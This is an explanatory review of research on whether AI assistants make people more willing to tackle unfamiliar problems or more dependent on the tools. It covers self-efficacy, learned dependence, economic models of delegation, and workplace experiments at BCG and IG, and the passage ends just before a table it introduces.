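# Does AI assistance make people more or less willing to take on unfamiliar problems? Evidence on confidence, skill and dependence

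## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions and write text or computer code on request. People use them for work they already know how to do and also for unfamiliar problems, meaning tasks that involve a field, method or tool in which they have little or no training or practice. A historian can ask for a statistical model, for example, and a nurse for a working web page. Some think this help widens the range of problems people are willing to take on, while others think it leaves people less skilled, quicker to give up and dependent on the tool. Researchers have gathered evidence for both views, and their findings can seem contradictory. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different quantities. Records of AI use mainly show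 people applying abilities they already have, while learning experiments test whether people gain new ones.

### One programmer, four outcomes

A programmer who has worked in Python for ten years has an idea for a tool that needs more speed than Python gives. Rust, a faster language with much stricter rules, would suit it, but she has never written any. Quispe and Xu (2026) explain in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* that programmers rarely take up a new language because learning one takes so much effort, even when their general problem-solving ability would carry over. But she now has a coding agent, an AI assistant that can edit files, run commands, read the resulting errors and try again, working from a description in ordinary English.

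Willingness is whether she begins the project at all. Persistence is whether she keeps working on a difficult task, instead of skipping or abandoning it, when something goes wrong. If she finishes, a third outcome is the quality of the tool she has built, which may be fast and correct or may fail on the first unusual input. A fourth is whether she can write Rust without the agent six months later. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and then draw conclusions about another.

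They come apart easily. Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many kinds of mistake before the code ever runs. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) points out that such extensive checks give agents rich feedback to work from. So an agent may get a Rust program running for someone who could not have written it and might struggle to read it. Quispe and Xu accordingly describe what they measure as "a production frontier, not a skill frontier". Their claim is that a Python developer can deliver a Rust project by directing and checking an agent. They do not claim that she learns Rust. (The checking matters: in their model, delegated work is worth nothing to a developer who cannot specify and verify it.)

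We use four terms to distinguish these outcomes. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task when AI is available, and unassisted performance is how well they do it when AI is unavailable. Skill acquisition is a lasting gain in unassisted performance. Knowledge distance is how far a task is from what the person already knows. For example, Rust is less distant for our programmer than for someone who has never written code.

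### Believing that one can do it

Willingness and persistence depend partly on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a particular kind of task. The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the idea in *Self-efficacy* (1977) and distinguished it from the belief that an action would pay off. The programmer may be certain that a Rust version would run faster and still not start, because she doubts she could write it. Bandura held that when people have adequate skills and incentives, self-efficacy strongly influences which activities they choose, how hard they try and how long they persist when they meet obstacles.

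Bandura named four sources of this belief. The most influential is one's own success, such as when the programmer got a small Rust program to work. Watching other people succeed, especially people like oneself, also helps, but it is weaker evidence about one's own ability. Encouragement can raise self-efficacy, but a bad experience easily undoes the gain. People also judge their ability by their bodily state, and take tension as a sign that the task is beyond them.

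Much of the early evidence came from treating phobias. *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency* (Bandura, 1982) reviews experiments in which people with a severe fear of snakes gained the most confidence when they faced the animals themselves, at first with help that the therapists later withdrew. The article also describes a case closer to learning a programming language, involving children with poor arithmetic and little interest in it. Those who worked towards a series of short-term goals grew more confident and, when free to choose, solved more problems than the others did.

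An AI assistant makes the belief ambiguous. The programmer may doubt that she can write Rust but rightly believe that she can get a Rust program written with the assistant's help. A researcher who asks only how confident she feels about programming will not learn which of these beliefs has changed.

### Handing work over

Cognitive offloading means using external resources to reduce the mental demands of a task. People offload memory to a shopping list and arithmetic to a calculator. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* observes that generative AI lets them offload reasoning, evaluation and creative work as well. They can do this to different degrees. In delegation, they have AI produce the answer, code or text, while in explanation-seeking they do the work themselves and ask AI for explanations, hints or feedback.

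Offloading is a behaviour and may do no harm. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* distinguishes deliberate offloading, in which a person hands over one operation knowing what it is and why they are doing so, from offloading that has become habitual. *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale* found that Chinese college students who reported more offloading also reported more dependence on AI, but this correlation does not show which leads to the other.

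Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had, which is different from failing to acquire one. Fan draws a similar line between "stock", ability that a person has largely formed and now uses, and "formation", ability still taking shape. Our programmer is in both states at once, since she has a stock of Python and is at the formation stage in Rust. If she lets the agent write all her Python and loses her fluency, that is deskilling. If she finishes the Rust tool knowing no Rust, she has not lost a skill she had. She has missed out on gaining one if she would otherwise have learned Rust the slow way, but if she would have shelved the idea, she has only gained a tool.

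Over-reliance means using or trusting AI output where one's own work or a check would have served better. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, define it as trust beyond what the system can do. They distinguish it from dependence, in which a useful tool becomes part of routine, and from addiction, which is compulsive use despite harm. Over-reliance is a fault of judgment and has little to do with hours of use. A programmer who ships an agent's code unread may well be over-relying on it even after a single use, whereas one who runs it all day and tests everything it writes is not. Researchers commonly measure reliance as the rate at which people accept an AI's suggestions, according to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026). They can tell little about over-reliance from that rate unless they also know how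 many of the accepted suggestions were wrong.

### Learned dependence and learned helplessness

Learned dependence is a habit, formed by using help, of seeking help or giving up without it, even on tasks one could do alone. The idea is older than AI assistants. Baltes (1996) gave a chapter to "learned dependency" in *The many faces of dependency in old age*. In an earlier study, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, Baltes, Honn and colleagues (1983) observed 40 nursing-home residents for 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart. The people around the residents consistently gave support when residents behaved dependently in looking after themselves, but did not respond when they managed alone. Because the study was observational, it cannot prove that these responses made anyone dependent. AI use is similar in that asking for help reliably brings it, but the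 parallel is loose because a programmer who writes her own code is not ignored as a result.

Learned helplessness arises from the opposite experience. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, recount the experiments of the 1960s that gave it its name. Some dogs could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received exactly the same shocks as a partner in the first, but nothing it did affected them. A third group received none. Later the experimenters put all the animals in a box where jumping a low hurdle stopped the shock, and only the second group failed to learn this. The researchers concluded that these dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Put as probabilities, for every action open to the animal,

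P(outcome | action) = P(outcome | no action).

Hiroto and Seligman (1975) adapted the design for people, who tried solvable or unsolvable problems and then took an anagram test. Baratta and colleagues have since reversed the explanation. Work on rats' brains suggests that prolonged distress makes animals passive by default, and that they have to learn that they have control.

On either account, helpless people stop trying because trying has not worked. People with learned dependence have found that asking for help works very well, and they need not be passive. *An Interactionist Perspective on Interpersonal Dependency* reports that people who rely on others often behave quite actively. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Dependency and Passivity*, the psychologist Robert Bornstein notes that the dependent student is the one who goes to the professor for help. If the agent goes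 offline for a day, a dependent programmer waits for it or looks for a substitute, while a helpless one would not have tried even with the agent running. Low self-efficacy is another reason people give up. Bandura kept it separate because people can doubt their own ability while believing that a more capable person's efforts would succeed.

The two states may still be connected. *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education* proposes that students who depend on AI stop seeing a link between their own effort and their results, and so become helpless. *The psychological mechanisms and behavioral determinants of academic integrity* describes the direct evidence on helplessness and AI use as limited.

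Heavy use alone does not establish dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies real conversations with AI, does not count extensive use for coding, research or learning as dependence when there is no emotional dependence. Young adults interviewed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) described something stronger than heavy use, a need to turn to a chatbot first and some distress when they could not reach one. The evidence that matters for learned dependence, in the sense used here, is what people do when the help is gone.

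### Two hypotheses

The empowerment hypothesis is that AI help lets people succeed at unfamiliar problems and that they become more confident and more capable. The dependence hypothesis is that people come to need the help and that their own skill and persistence stagnate or decline. Each hypothesis makes predictions about all four outcomes, both while people have AI and after it is removed.

| Outcome | Empowerment, AI present | Dependence, AI present | Empowerment, AI removed | Dependence, AI removed |
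|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to start | Takes on more problems, and more distant ones | Takes on more problems, by delegating them | Still attempts more than before using AI | Attempts no more than before, or less |
| Persistence | Works longer at the hard parts | Hands over at the first difficulty | Keeps going at least as long as before | Gives up sooner, even on manageable tasks |
| Quality of the result | Rises | Rises, apart from errors the person fails to catch | Better than earlier unassisted work | No better than before, or worse |
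| Skill kept afterwards | Not measurable | Not measurable | Grows | Does not grow, or shrinks |

The empowerment and dependence hypotheses make largely the same predictions about willingness and quality when people have AI available. A study that finds people attempt more with an assistant therefore supports empowerment but is not evidence against dependence.

Both can also be true of one person. Suppose the programmer ships her Rust tool and starts an iPhone app in Swift, another language she does not know. When the agent is then unavailable for a week, she touches neither project and gives up on a Python bug that she would have fixed two years earlier. She is more willing than ever to take on unfamiliar problems with AI, but she persists less without it than she used to. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) cites a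 study that found a similar mixture among university students, in whom frequent AI use went with both greater confidence and greater dependence.

### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots existed. Performance is what a person can be observed doing during practice or with support. Learning is a lasting change that the person can draw on later and apply to new problems. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review by Soderstrom and Bjork, calls performance "often an unreliable index" of learning. For example, a student who crams can pass a test on Friday and forget the material within a month. Bjork (1999) noted that some ways of training produce quick improvement but poor retention, so good progress during practice can mislead learners.

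Fan puts the distinction into symbols. Let Y be the immediate output, such as the finished Rust tool. Let K₀ be a person's unassisted capability before a period of AI use and K₁ the same capability afterwards. Learning is then the change

ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

While the agent is running, Y combines its contribution with the programmer's, and inspecting the tool can't separate the two. Y can be excellent while ΔK is zero or negative, so only a test without AI measures learning, and a good test comes after a delay and includes problems new to the person. Deskilling shows up as a negative ΔK in a skill the person already had. To detect a skill that someone failed to acquire, researchers need a comparison group that did the same work without AI.

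Published research often blurs this distinction. Yan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 studies under the heading of "student learning" and reported a large gain in academic performance. They think the gain probably reflects immediate success on the tasks. In another study they cite, AI help improved the feedback that students gave one another, but the improvement shrank once the help was gone. A test without AI, however, shows little about how someone will do in a job where the assistant is always on, so assisted performance is the right measure there.

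### Experiments, effect sizes and selection

In a randomized experiment, researchers decide by chance who gets AI and who does not. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the AI.

Researchers often express such a difference in standard deviations, which makes results from different tests comparable:

effect size = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

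The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The meta-analysis that Yan and colleagues criticise reported an effect of 0.7 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with AI did better than about 76 percent of those without it.

Selection is a pre-existing difference between people who use AI and people who don't, which can be mistaken for an effect of AI. In Quispe and Xu's data, for example, a developer who has already decided to build something in Rust may install the agent because Rust is unfamiliar to her. Her first use of the agent and her first Rust code then appear in the same month, although the agent did not prompt her decision. Selection can also occur in a randomized experiment. Fan points out that researchers may assign access to AI at random but let participants choose how to use it, and those who ask for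 explanations instead of answers may already have been stronger or keener learners.

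## Theories of how help changes what people attempt

People often decide whether to take on a problem by a rough calculation. In its simplest form, a person makes the attempt if

chance of success × value of success > perceived cost.

People estimate all three quantities themselves, and self-efficacy affects their estimate of the chance of success. In an illustrative example, the Python programmer puts her chance of building the Rust tool alone at 0.3. She values the finished tool at 100 and rates the time and frustration at 40 on the same scale. The expected value is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is less than 40, so she does not start. With an agent, she puts her chance at 0.7 and the time and frustration at 25. The expected value is then 0.7 × 100 = 70, which is more than 25, so she starts. Theories of AI help differ over which of these estimates AI changes and what happens to them once the AI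 is gone.

### The cost of entering an unfamiliar language

Quispe and Xu model the decision to start. They trace the barrier to an idea from the economists Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), who treated expertise as knowledge that people build up by using a technology. People lose part of that knowledge when they switch to another technology, and they lose more when the leap is bigger, so a sufficiently expert person may rationally never switch. Our programmer is so productive in Python that she would give up far more output than a novice would by spending a few months as a Rust beginner, so her reluctance need not come from timidity.

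In Quispe and Xu's model, a developer meets opportunities of varying value in each language, and starting on one has a fixed cost. She can work alone, where her output depends on her skill in that language and she risks turning out to be bad at it. She can also work with a conversational assistant, which suggests code and explains errors, but she still has to read the suggestions, adapt them and fit them together. Quispe and Xu assume that the benefit of this help is proportional to the skill she already has. She has almost no skill in Rust, so the help is not worth the trouble of asking for, and the assistant does not change her decision about whether to start.

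Delegated execution works differently. The agent carries out a share of the work, and how well it does depends on its own competence and on her general ability to specify a task and check the result. Neither requires much Rust. In return she pays for computing, spends effort on verification and accepts some risk of errors that slip past her. Leaving risk aside, the agent lowers the minimum value a project must have before she will start it by

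B = λ(az − sμ) − κ − r.

λ is the share of the work the agent does, az is what it can produce under her direction, sμ is what she expects from her own skill in the language, κ is the effort of verification and r is the cost of computing. Suppose, in made-up units, that λ is 0.8, az is 40, sμ is 5, κ is 10 and r is 2. Then B = 0.8 × (40 − 5) − (10 + 2) = 16. If she previously needed a project to be worth 55, she now needs it to be worth only 39.

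Projects valued between 39 and 55 are worth doing with an agent, but not alone or with a chatbot. Quispe and Xu call this range the activation band. The person would have done more valuable projects anyway and still leaves less valuable ones alone. If the verification cost were 26 instead of 10, B would be zero and the agent would make no new project worthwhile. An agent replaces more of the person's own weak work in a distant language, but Quispe and Xu assume that its output there is also harder to check, so knowledge distance has two opposing effects.

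The model predicts that able specialists will expand the most into unfamiliar programming languages, because they have many left to try and can check work with little effort. It also predicts that first uses of languages will jump when people adopt an agent and then fall back as they run out of untried ones, while the total number each person has ever used keeps growing. Quispe and Xu test both predictions on public coding records.

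One of Quispe and Xu's results, as they admit, follows almost automatically from their model. A developer can always ignore the agent, so having the option cannot reduce the number of languages worth using. Their more interesting claim, that agents open up unfamiliar languages and chatbots do not, relies heavily on the assumption that conversation gives a beginner nothing to build on. That assumption is doubtful for someone who asks the chatbot to teach her the basics. What she learned would raise her skill and eventually lower the barrier even for unassisted work, but Quispe and Xu treat learning as a secondary extension of the model.

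### A tutor that can also write the essay

Contractor and Reyes (2026) present a model of learning in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. In it, a student has to write an essay on an unfamiliar topic and can't turn the task down. The model is about how much effort the student puts in and how much they know afterwards.

The student divides effort between research, r, which means reading and searching, and writing, w. Both produce knowledge, K, and the quality of the essay, Q, depends on the writing and on what the student knows:

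K = θ₁r + θ₂w

Q = w + φK

The θs measure how much each kind of effort teaches, and φ how much knowledge improves the essay. Let k be the value the student places on a unit of knowledge and q the reward for a unit of essay quality. Effort grows more tiring the more of it there is, at a total cost of (r² + w²)/2. (This simplifies the original slightly by fixing how tiring effort is.)

The student keeps working until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. A unit of research yields θ₁ units of knowledge. Each of those is worth k for its own sake and a further φq because it makes the essay better. Writing earns the same two rewards through knowledge, and also improves the essay directly. So the student chooses

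r = θ₁(k + φq)

w = θ₂(k + φq) + q.

AI can act as a tutor, explaining confusing passages and answering follow-up questions. This raises the return to research from θ₁ to θ₁ + τ, and the student responds by doing more research. But AI can also write the essay, at some fixed quality. Once it does, nothing the student reads or writes affects what they hand in, and every term with a q in it disappears:

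r = θ₁k

w = θ₂k.

(With tutoring as well, r is (θ₁ + τ)k.) The student still makes some effort because they value knowing things. But the AI has removed another of their reasons to work, so they do less of both activities and learn less, even though it has not misinformed them.

Contractor and Reyes set all the basic quantities to 1 for an illustrative chart. Those values give the results below, where "tutoring" means help good enough to double the return to research.

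| How the student uses AI | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tutoring only | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| AI writes the essay, no tutoring | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AI writes the essay, with tutoring | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Even excellent tutoring only brings a student who delegates their essay to AI back to where they would have been without it. The student also loses part of the benefit of the tutoring, because better understanding no longer improves their essay.

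A sensible student may still delegate to an AI that writes worse essays than they do, because it saves effort. With these values and no tutoring, the student's own essay would have a quality of 8, but they would delegate to an AI that could reach 5.5. With good tutoring, their own essay would reach 14, and they would delegate only if the AI could reach at least 10. Students who care more about knowledge are also less likely to delegate, so delegation selects for those who care less about it.

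The model treats delegation as all or nothing, but students often mix the two uses. Contractor and Reyes also built the model to explain their own experiment, in which access to AI raised undergraduates' later unassisted scores on average, so that result isn't an independent test of it. However, the reasoning about incentives doesn't depend on the experiment, and it applies to our programmer as well as to students.

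Suppose she finishes the Rust tool, loses access to the agent, and then meets a similar project. Success is again worth 100 to her, and the effort of working alone again counts as 40. If she used the agent for explanations and wrote much of the code herself, her chance of success alone may have risen to 0.5. The expected value is then 50, which exceeds 40, so she still tries. If she delegated the work, her chance is still 0.3, and an expected value of 30 is not enough. She has a working Rust tool in either case, but only using the agent for explanations has expanded what she will attempt alone.

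### Why people might give up sooner

In that example, delegation leaves her no worse off than before she had the agent. Experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest how she could end up worse off. People who had just lost an AI assistant tended to skip more problems than people who had never had one. Liu and colleagues propose two mechanisms for this.

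One theory is that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. When AI regularly finishes a task in seconds, people begin to measure other work against that speed, and doing the task by hand feels more laborious than it used to. Liu and colleagues compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to better circumstances and then judge everything else by them. Each task a person hands over can make the next unaided one seem more tedious, which makes handing that one over more attractive too.

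Under the same rule, this could narrow the range of problems she attempts. Suppose the programmer would once have tackled a Python bug alone, with a 0.45 chance of success, a value of 100 and a perceived cost of 40. Her expected value was 45, which exceeded the cost, so she attempted it. After a year of instant answers, her skill and the bug's difficulty are unchanged, but the same work feels like a cost of 50, so she leaves it alone.

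The other mechanism is that people come to know less about their own ability. People find out what they can do by struggling with problems and sometimes solving them. If AI steps in early each time, they miss that evidence. They also learn less about their ability from a success shared with an agent. If our programmer's estimate of her chance slipped from 0.45 to 0.35 while her real ability stayed the same, she would also drop the bug, since 35 is less than 40.

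But someone who has not worked alone for a year may overrate or underrate her ability, and if she overrates it, she would take on too much. Lost self-knowledge therefore explains falling persistence only if people come to underrate themselves, or if they give up when a problem proves harder than they expected. The implication of a shifted sense of time is clearer: people should start skipping even problems they are sure they can solve. Liu and colleagues offer both mechanisms as possibilities. They recorded how often people solved and skipped problems, which cannot show whether felt effort or self-knowledge had changed.

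### How much help to give

People who build tutoring software faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. *Exploring the assistance dilemma in experiments with cognitive tutors* (Koedinger and Aleven, 2007) discusses programs that follow a student's work step by step and offer hints and feedback. The dilemma is how to balance giving information with withholding it so that the student learns the most. Students who get too little help get stuck and waste time, while those who get too much reach the answer without the practice that would have taught them something.

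Liu and colleagues cite this work when they argue that good mentors know when not to help, whereas AI assistants rarely refuse. The designer of a cognitive tutor also decides how much help to give, while someone using a general-purpose assistant usually decides for herself, often with a deadline. Contractor and Reyes model a person in this position, who has a strong incentive to take the finished answer.

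Withholding help is also riskier when the problem is unfamiliar. Without help, our programmer would not have started the Rust tool, so she would have learned nothing from building it. She needs enough help to make the project worth attempting, but she also needs to do enough of the work herself to learn from it. An agent might manage both if it set up the project and explained the compiler errors while she wrote the main functions. This would probably be slower than having the agent do everything, so she may not choose it.

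### Effects over years

If handing over work once makes people more tempted to do it again, small effects could build up. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) use equations to explore this kind of feedback over the long run. They track two abilities, reasoning in new situations and accumulated knowledge, and let AI change how each develops and contributes to the other. If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge enough, the stable state in which both abilities persist can disappear. AI can also improve cognition in the model. Jolakoski and colleagues treat irreversible decline as a hypothesis, and they identify conditions that would produce it but do not show that those conditions hold.

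Economists studying the long run have instead asked who will pay for people to learn. In Garicano and Rayo's *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013), a novice who has no cash works for an expert in exchange for training. The novice can leave at any time with whatever they have learned and stays only because there is more to learn, so the expert has a reason to teach slowly. In a later version of the paper, Garicano and Rayo show that the expert profits most by first teaching the novice just enough to produce 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the efficient output.

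AI threatens this bargain because it can do much of the menial work that novices exchange for training. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo says "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI may also make fully trained people more productive, which would increase the gain from training someone. Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, compare the output of a fully trained graduate with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the graduate's output is more than e (about 2.72) times the novice's, training is sure to be at least as profitable as before AI.

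Another version of *Training in the Age of AI* compares what a graduate produces with AI to what AI produces alone. Training is safe if the ratio is above e, or about 2.7. If the graduate produces 100 and AI alone produces 30, the ratio is 3.3 and training is safe. If AI alone produces 50, the ratio is 2 and training is no longer guaranteed, although it may still be profitable. The threshold appears to come from the original bargain, because the expert can still start the novice at the level that was already most profitable as long as AI's output is below 1/e of the graduate's.

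The result depends on novices being unable to pay for training up front or credibly promise to pay later. Kellogg Insight mentions government grants and loans, or agreements to work for lower pay after training, as ways around this, though each has drawbacks. The bargain also matters less if novices can learn much from AI itself, as Contractor and Reyes's tutored students do. Where it does matter, people may be willing to take on unfamiliar work but find that no employer will hire them as beginners.

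In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) consider a whole community. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how Rust manages memory, from knowledge of a particular situation, such as why one program keeps crashing. Good decisions need both. Someone who works through a problem learns about their own situation and also adds a little to general knowledge, perhaps by posting the solution on a programming question-and-answer site such as Stack Overflow. People gain almost nothing personally from that contribution, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to work.

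In the basic model, AI gives advice only about particular situations. People then make better decisions with less effort, and at first they are better off. But general knowledge goes out of date unless people keep renewing it, and they renew it less when they make less effort. As general knowledge shrinks, effort becomes less worthwhile, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that knowing one's own situation is useless without general knowledge.

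Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, the percentage by which effort changes when the return to it changes by one percent. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is very small, maintaining it takes effort in proportion to X², but people choose effort in proportion to X raised to the power ε/2. For numbers close to zero, a higher power gives a smaller result, so effort falls short when ε/2 is greater than 2, that is, when ε is above 4. A community that begins with too little general knowledge then loses all of it, and sufficiently accurate AI causes every community to lose it, whatever its starting level. If ε is below 4, knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower the more accurate the AI is. In both cases, very accurate advice eventually makes people worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that deliberately making AI's advice less accurate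 could help in the long run, and that better ways of pooling human knowledge always would.

An elasticity of 4 is a very strong response, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this pivotal quantity. It also disputes the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention protein design as a field where AI has advanced science, and in an extension of the model where AI generates some general knowledge, the worst outcome is a low stock of it instead of none. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model consists of identical cohorts that never overlap. In reality, people who learned before AI can teach those who came later, and Robbins argues that including overlapping generations would change the results about stability.

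Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, which is consistent with programmers taking their questions to AI. The decline leaves fewer public answers for others to find, but it does not show that programmers know less.

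## Experiments on unfamiliar work done with AI at hand

Two experiments from 2024 tested how well people do unfamiliar work with AI, which anyone deciding whether to take on such work has to guess. In each, researchers gave employees tasks from another profession and let only some of them use AI. The employees did not choose the tasks, so the results are better evidence of how well people perform with AI than of how willing they are to try unfamiliar work.

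### Consultants doing data science

The larger experiment took place in March and April 2024 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly divided 986 consultants into two equal groups. One group received ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 15 to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The other worked without AI and received training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow. Of the 986 consultants, 573 began the experiment and 487 completed both of their tasks. Dropout rates did not clearly differ between the groups.

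Each consultant worked on two of three tasks, with up to 90 minutes for each. The coding task was to write Python code that cleaned and merged two sets of sales data and picked out five top customers. The statistics task was to correct flawed analyses of the kind ChatGPT might produce and to interpret charts. The prediction task was to build a model from past international football results that could guide an investor. Wiles and colleagues designed all three so that GPT-4 would get them wrong on its own. More than 60 percent of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics.

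To set a benchmark, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the same tasks without AI. The scores below are in percentage points above or below their average.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 18 |

(The prediction gain is 17 or 18 points, depending on the statistical adjustments.)

These are large gains for people working outside their field. The remaining gap between them and the data scientists was small enough to be due to chance on coding, but not on the other two tasks. However, the coding score counts how many of ten steps a person got right, and a program that gets most of the steps right may not be much use if it lists the wrong customers. Wiles and colleagues had planned to score the final answer but changed the measure because almost nobody reached it. Five people with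 ChatGPT named the right customers, and nobody without it did.

Consultants with ChatGPT also finished the coding task about 9 minutes sooner than the other group, which averaged 78 minutes, and the prediction task about 14 minutes sooner. ChatGPT made no clear difference to the time taken on the statistics task.

Consultants with ChatGPT were also more likely to submit work. On the coding task, 167 people with ChatGPT submitted something, compared with 133 without it, partly because more people in the ChatGPT group had started the experiment. Among those who started and were assigned the coding task, ChatGPT raised the submission rate by about 7 percentage points, from 78 percent, but the evidence that this was more than chance is weak. The increase was similar on the statistics task and only 2 points on the prediction task. ChatGPT therefore probably helped some people finish an assigned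 task, but most consultants without it also submitted something.

### What the consultants could do alone

At the end, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it earlier did no better overall than those who had not. Wiles and colleagues therefore compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that strengthens its wearer only while it is on. One participant said, "I've become a coder now and I don't know how to code" (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*).

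The consultants without ChatGPT worked on the same tasks with a search engine and spent longer on two of them. The comparison therefore shows that ChatGPT users learned no more than search engine users, not that ChatGPT prevented learning. Sack and colleagues add that people who had done the coding task scored the same on the final assessment as people who had not, so an hour or so of unfamiliar work seems to have taught neither group much that the questions could detect.

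The questions were a crude measure of learning. One asked for the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses, and about nine in ten of the consultants without ChatGPT got it right, which left little room for improvement. The question on Python was harder, and about 35 percent of each group answered it correctly, but the margin of error allows for a true difference of up to 8 points in either direction. The consultants also didn't know they would be tested, so they had no reason to study. Trials designed to measure learning can give a better answer.

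Using ChatGPT changed consultants' opinion of it. Before and after the tasks, consultants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer various questions correctly, and the two groups began with similar levels of confidence. Wiles and colleagues expected experience to make people better judges of what it could do. Instead, on all four of the final questions that GPT-4 could not handle, including one that asked for the best move in a game of noughts and crosses, users were 5 to 10 percentage points more confident in it than non-users. On the three questions it could handle, users were clearly more confident on only one.

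This can affect what people attempt, because they judge their chance of success with AI partly by what they think AI can do. An experience that encourages someone to start a second unfamiliar project may also make them too optimistic about it. In the experiment, consultants who overrated GPT-4 from the start gained somewhat less from it than others did, but still a good deal.

The researchers had some stake in the outcome. Most of them worked for BCG at some point, one worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and BCG paid Wiles as a consultant during the experiment.

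### Technologists writing about investing

BCG's consultants were not data scientists, but they had some related experience. They cleaned data in programs such as Excel, and Sack and colleagues stress that the consultants knew what a correct result should look like. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) set out to vary how far people's expertise was from the task. They ran their experiment at IG, a British online trading firm that publishes articles about investing on its website.

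*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which 78 people each planned an article, choosing its structure and key points, and then wrote it. Of these, 12 were web analysts, who write such articles as part of their job, 26 were marketing specialists, who do related work but do not usually write articles, and 40 were software developers, data scientists and other technologists. The researchers gave a random selection of participants an AI tool made for IG. Graders scored the plans and the articles from 1 to 5.

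| Occupation | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, and better than the web analysts did without it. When writing the articles, the marketing specialists with AI nearly matched the analysts with AI, but the technologists fell short, and AI barely changed the quality of their articles. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the technologists' averages as 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, whereas Rand gives 3.42 as the figure with AI. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point where AI stops closing the gap the "GenAI wall".

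However, AI saved a lot of time. Across all participants, writing took an average of 22 minutes with AI and 87 without, and planning took 23 minutes instead of 63. If the technologists saved as much time as everyone else, AI let them write an article that was just as mediocre in about a quarter of the time, which could still make them more willing to write one.

Interviews with the participants suggest why the technologists gained so little in quality. According to Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, they treated the article like technical documentation and edited the AI's draft accordingly. They cut the marketing language, shortened the text below the length that search engines favour and removed the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist admitted to having "added random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing. (Bojinov is one of the researchers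 who ran the experiment.)

According to Harvard Business Review, the failing was different: many technologists simply pasted in the AI's suggestions because they could not judge them. Both failings could occur in different people, but those who spoil good drafts should edit less, while those who paste in poor ones should edit more. Grading the AI's drafts before anyone edited them would show which problem was bigger. If an untouched draft scored 3.9, the wall would be largely the result of people's edits, and a technologist could overcome it by leaving the text alone.

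The groups at IG were also small. If half of the 12 web analysts had AI, their average with AI comes from six people. Suppose that scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.7, which is only a guess. The margin of error on the difference between 6 analysts and 20 technologists would then be

1.96 × 0.7 × √(1/6 + 1/20) ≈ 0.64,

which is more than the gap of about 0.54 between them. The claim that marketing specialists matched the analysts is just as shaky, since with so few analysts a real gap of half a point could easily go unnoticed. The comparison between marketing specialists and technologists involves more people, with a margin of about 0.49 and a gap of about 0.50, and is the better evidence for a wall.

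Comparing three occupations also cannot isolate the effect of distance from the task, because technologists differ in other ways, such as preferring short, direct prose. Accountants may know as little about marketing as software developers do, but might have left the AI's draft intact.

### Does AI help most where people know least?

The two experiments seem to disagree. At IG, AI did not improve the quality of writing by the people furthest from the task. But Sack and colleagues report that BCG consultants who had never written code reached 84 percent of the data scientists' benchmark on the coding task with ChatGPT, compared with 29 percent without it.

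The BCG results look less contradictory task by task. The table shows the gain from ChatGPT on each task in percentage points, calculated from Wiles and colleagues' estimates.

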